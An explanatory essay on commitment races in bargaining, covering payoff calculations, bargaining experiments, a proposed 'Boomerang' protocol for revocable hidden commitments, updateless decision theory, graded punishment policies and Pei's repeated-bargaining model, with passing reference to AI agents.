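How good this reasoning is depends on how strongly the counterpart would react. Suppose a system demands 60, a counterpart that has not locked accepts 40, a system that backs down gets 40, and a conflict leaves both with nothing. Let p be the probability that the counterpart locks when facing an unconditional demand, and p′ the probability when facing a revocable one. The unconditional demand earns 60(1 − p) on average, and the revocable one earns 60 − 20p′.

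The unconditional demand is better only if p′ > 3p, that is, only if a reputation for backing down more than triples the risk that the counterpart locks. If the counterpart would lock at least a third of the time anyway, the system never does better by refusing to back down. The delay in the example also weakens the objection, because a counterpart that locks before it can verify anything can exploit a revocable demand only by predicting that it is revocable.

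People with irrevocable commitments have done better than the theory suggests. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided 12 euros. The proposer suggested a division and the responder set a minimum acceptable share. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

In one version, responders could commit to a minimum offer in advance. A purely selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, but most committed to about half. When proposers could commit at the same time, they also chose about half. By the late rounds, almost no money was wasted in either version, while pairs without the option to commit were still failing to agree.

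Both sides can easily recognise an equal split of 12 euros, and Chlaß and Miettinen find signs that a concern for equal opportunity influenced the choices. Agents dividing something harder to measure may not have such an obvious division to agree on, as the two notions of bullying illustrate.

Requiring everyone's consent can also encourage damaging commitments. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can declare that they will reject any offer below a certain level. There is always an inefficient equilibrium if agreement must be unanimous, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule. Majority rule probably has this effect because the others can leave out a member who demands too much. A joint rewrite that needs every owner's signature resembles the unanimous case.

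### A commitment that can come back

The proposed Boomerang protocol would make commitments revocable without revealing in advance who will back down. The name refers to a driver who throws out the steering wheel and gets one last chance to catch it.

Agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or one run by an international body. The system must establish when each agent published its commitment, and committing there must be cheaper, easier or more credible than committing elsewhere. The protocol has four rules.

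The first rule makes every commitment tentative for a fixed period. Nobody can shorten this period, since agents would otherwise race to end it.

Under the second rule, an agent can withdraw the commitment during this period. Before the period ends, the agent must submit its final decision as a cryptographic hash, a code that hides the decision but lets others check it later. The agent adds random data before hashing so that nobody can discover the decision by testing likely answers. After the period ends, the agent reveals the decision, and the system rejects the commitment if the decision does not match the hash. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages the agent from showing it to an opponent.

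Under the third rule, an agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own tentative period ends after the other agent's. The agent that published second can therefore adapt to the one that published first, but not the reverse.

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing the same version of Chicken, with a one-minute tentative period and three minutes before a possible collision.

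| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to dare. |
| 0:02 | Bob, who has not yet seen this, also publishes a commitment to dare. |
| 0:53 | Bob submits a hidden decision to withdraw if Alice does not. |
| 0:55 | Alice submits a hidden decision not to withdraw. |
| 1:01–1:02 | The tentative periods end, first Alice's and then Bob's. |
| 1:04–1:07 | Both reveal their decisions, so Alice dares and Bob swerves. |

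Without the protocol, they would have collided. Bob's conditional decision is also sensible. If Alice withdraws, Bob gets 10 whether or not his decision is conditional. If she does not, he loses 20 with a conditional decision and 100 with an unconditional one. Bob could gain from an unconditional decision only if it made Alice more likely to withdraw, but she is not supposed to know about it until her own decision is final.

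Alice now gets 10 and Bob gets −20, although they could have shared 10 by stopping. The fourth rule lets them renegotiate. A later committer may let an earlier one make its decision depend on the later one's, and the earlier committer may refuse.

At 0:37, for example, Bob could offer to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 unit if she withdraws. Alice submits a decision to withdraw unless Bob backs out. Bob confirms the offer after 1:37, and both cars stop. Alice gets 11, a gain of 1, and Bob gets −1, a gain of 19.

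Alice could also refuse the offer and wait for a better one. Since Bob would otherwise lose 20, he would accept any deal in which he lost less, and Alice could in principle get almost 30. But if she waits too long, Bob may not have time to make another offer. The proposed remedy is a deadline for offers and a minimum wait before refusing one, so that both know which offer is the last.

Agents still race to publish first under the protocol, but it is designed to limit racing to the opening moments and make a tie harmless. This requires an extra rule against submitting a final decision too soon, because an agent that did so immediately would hint that it did not intend to withdraw.

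Commitments made outside the system are the most serious difficulty. If Bob can lock his car on "dare" by some other means, Alice has to withdraw or crash, whatever the protocol has recorded. Other members could penalise outside commitments, but punishing Bob would leave them worse off too, and each would prefer that the others do it. They would all be tempted to forgive him afterwards, which is the same weakness that makes other punishments vulnerable to renegotiation. An agent that already has a strategic advantage would also have little reason to join the system.

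A trusted intermediary could defeat the secrecy rule. Bob could announce that he will dare unconditionally and pay a reliable third party to add the random data and submit the decision for him. Alice would believe him, but she would lack the data needed to cancel his commitment.

Reputation can also give Bob a reason to ignore Alice's earlier commitment and crash. He loses 80 more by crashing than by swerving, but gains 30 each time a later opponent withdraws as a result instead of making him swerve. If he is patient, three such opponents are enough to make up the loss. Anonymity would prevent this, but it would also prevent agents from building a reputation for keeping agreements. Erasing the records of ruthless agents would make others suspicious of anyone without a record.

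### Whether updateless agents escape the race

Some decision theorists believe that sufficiently rational agents would not get into commitment races. Their hope is based partly on updatelessness, which means following the policy that looked best before learning anything.

A bet on a fair coin shows the appeal of being updateless. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the same person pays you $1,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads will refuse, because paying no longer brings any benefit. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent follows that policy even after seeing heads, without needing a separate commitment.

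Such an agent can resist threats in the same way, by refusing them as a policy, which discourages people from making them. But the best policy depends on what the agent initially believes about others. In the locking game, "always dare" is better than remaining revisable if the agent is more than 16/17 sure that the other will remain revisable. Two updateless agents that both start with this much confidence will both dare and collide, even though each followed its policy correctly.

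Sceptics conclude that updatelessness moves the race to an earlier stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise treats a decision to become updateless as a commitment in itself.

Defenders reply that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they can adopt a policy of learning everything and responding however their earlier selves would have wanted. Sceptics accept this, but point out that the agent still has to decide in advance which discoveries may change its actions. An opponent may exploit an agent whose actions depend on what it learns about that opponent, but an agent that ignores what it learns may end up in a conflict it could have avoided. Learning everything first and then choosing what to use would not help, since that choice would depend on what the agent had learned.

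Another reply is that sensible agents would make bullying unprofitable. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. The second can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the first expects less than $5 and has no reason to make the demand. If the first demands $6 anyway, the two will still usually reach a deal.

The same method works in the locking game. If a revisable player responds to a lock by daring with probability 1/22, the player who locked expects 5, the same as from remaining revisable. Any higher probability makes locking unprofitable. At 1/22, the revisable player expects about −23.6, compared with −20 from always swerving.

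Both players would also like to cancel this punishment once a lock is in place. The player who resists would gain 3.6 by swerving, and the other's expected payoff would rise from 5 to 10. The policy deters only if the resisting player would not abandon it, either alone or at the other's urging. An updateless agent could follow it, but an agent that reconsidered its options after each discovery could not.

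It also requires roughly compatible ideas of fairness. An agent that considers $6 fair might adopt a policy of punishing anyone who resists its demand. Each agent would then punish the other to make it back down, and both might fail to do so in time.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) suggests a graded punishment for such cases. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Both sides choose their commitments before looking at each other's. If their demands overlap, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it was willing to leave. Each then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand.

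When both demand 51 per cent of a pie, each is willing to leave 49, and the final share x satisfies

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

so each gets 47 per cent. A small disagreement thus destroys 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it. Larger disagreements cost much more. If both demand 60 per cent, as in the Center's example, the same rule leaves each with 20.

The further punishment is needed because a side that lost only its excess could demand 70 per cent without risk, hoping the other side would demand little.

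A later comment on the essay describes a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception for opponents that locked their demands without knowing about the exception. Yielding to them seems harmless, since the exception could not have encouraged them to lock. But if many agents reason this way, opponents that lock their demands without knowing about the exception do well, and the commitment race may start again.

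Greater intelligence may not settle the dispute. A stronger Go player can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents could get better at both cooperating and exploiting cooperation. Agents that commit early gain a lot when others yield but lose a lot when they don't, while cautious agents avoid conflict but concede more often. Nobody has shown which kind would last longer.

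### When each division becomes the next starting point

Repeated bargaining can give agents a reason to commit to moderate demands. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) analyses two players who divide one unit of a good in every period. Each can stay flexible or commit, at a small cost c, to demanding between half and all of the good. If only one commits, that player gets the demanded share and the other gets the rest. Incompatible commitments destroy that period's good. If both are flexible, they divide the good according to the status quo.

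When the players' actions cannot affect the status quo, no player commits to less than the whole. Committing to no more than one's status quo share wastes c, because staying flexible is at least as good. Once both players have ruled out such commitments, committing to a share β below 1 is worse than committing to the whole with probability β and staying flexible otherwise.

The result is inefficient because each additional bit of the good is worth less to a player than the last. For example, if a share x is worth √x, an equal split is worth about 0.71 to each player, or 1.41 in total. Pei proves that without influence over the status quo, the players' average payoffs add up to at most 1.

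In the main model, Pei finds equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs commit to exactly half in almost every period, even though the rules would seem to make greed more attractive. The most recent successful division becomes the next status quo, so a player who takes everything once gains a lasting advantage.

With √x as before, δ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, Pei's equations give the following probabilities after an equal split.

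| Choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| Commit to half | 97.6% |
| Stay flexible | 2.4% |
| Commit to everything | About 0.01% |

A player who demands everything will usually meet the other's commitment to half, lose that period's share and leave the status quo unchanged. The demand succeeds only if the other player is flexible, and this small chance of a lasting gain just offsets the likely loss. Staying flexible saves the cost of committing but carries a tiny risk that the other player will take everything and make that the new status quo, after which the flexible player can expect nothing. Both players therefore commit to half mainly to protect themselves, and each gets an average of about 0.70.

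The players' commitments change if one player has already taken everything. That player then almost always commits to taking everything again, and the other almost always stays flexible. This outcome is unfair but wastes very little, so the players have almost nothing to gain by renegotiating.

Pei requires that, at every possible status quo, the players' current and continuation payoffs come close to the best available combinations as the players become patient and the payoff they lose by committing becomes small. This test is neither stricter nor looser than Farrell and Maskin's strong test, which applies exactly at a given discount factor but compares agreements only with others that could survive renegotiation. Pei's equilibria therefore sustain fair demands without a punishment that both players would want to cancel.

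The players can renegotiate only at the start of a period, before they commit. If their commitments then clash, they lose that period's good, because backing down would be even worse for them. The loss is small because every commitment expires at the end of the period. If two AI systems had each permanently locked their successors into demanding 60 per cent, the same clash would recur in every later period.
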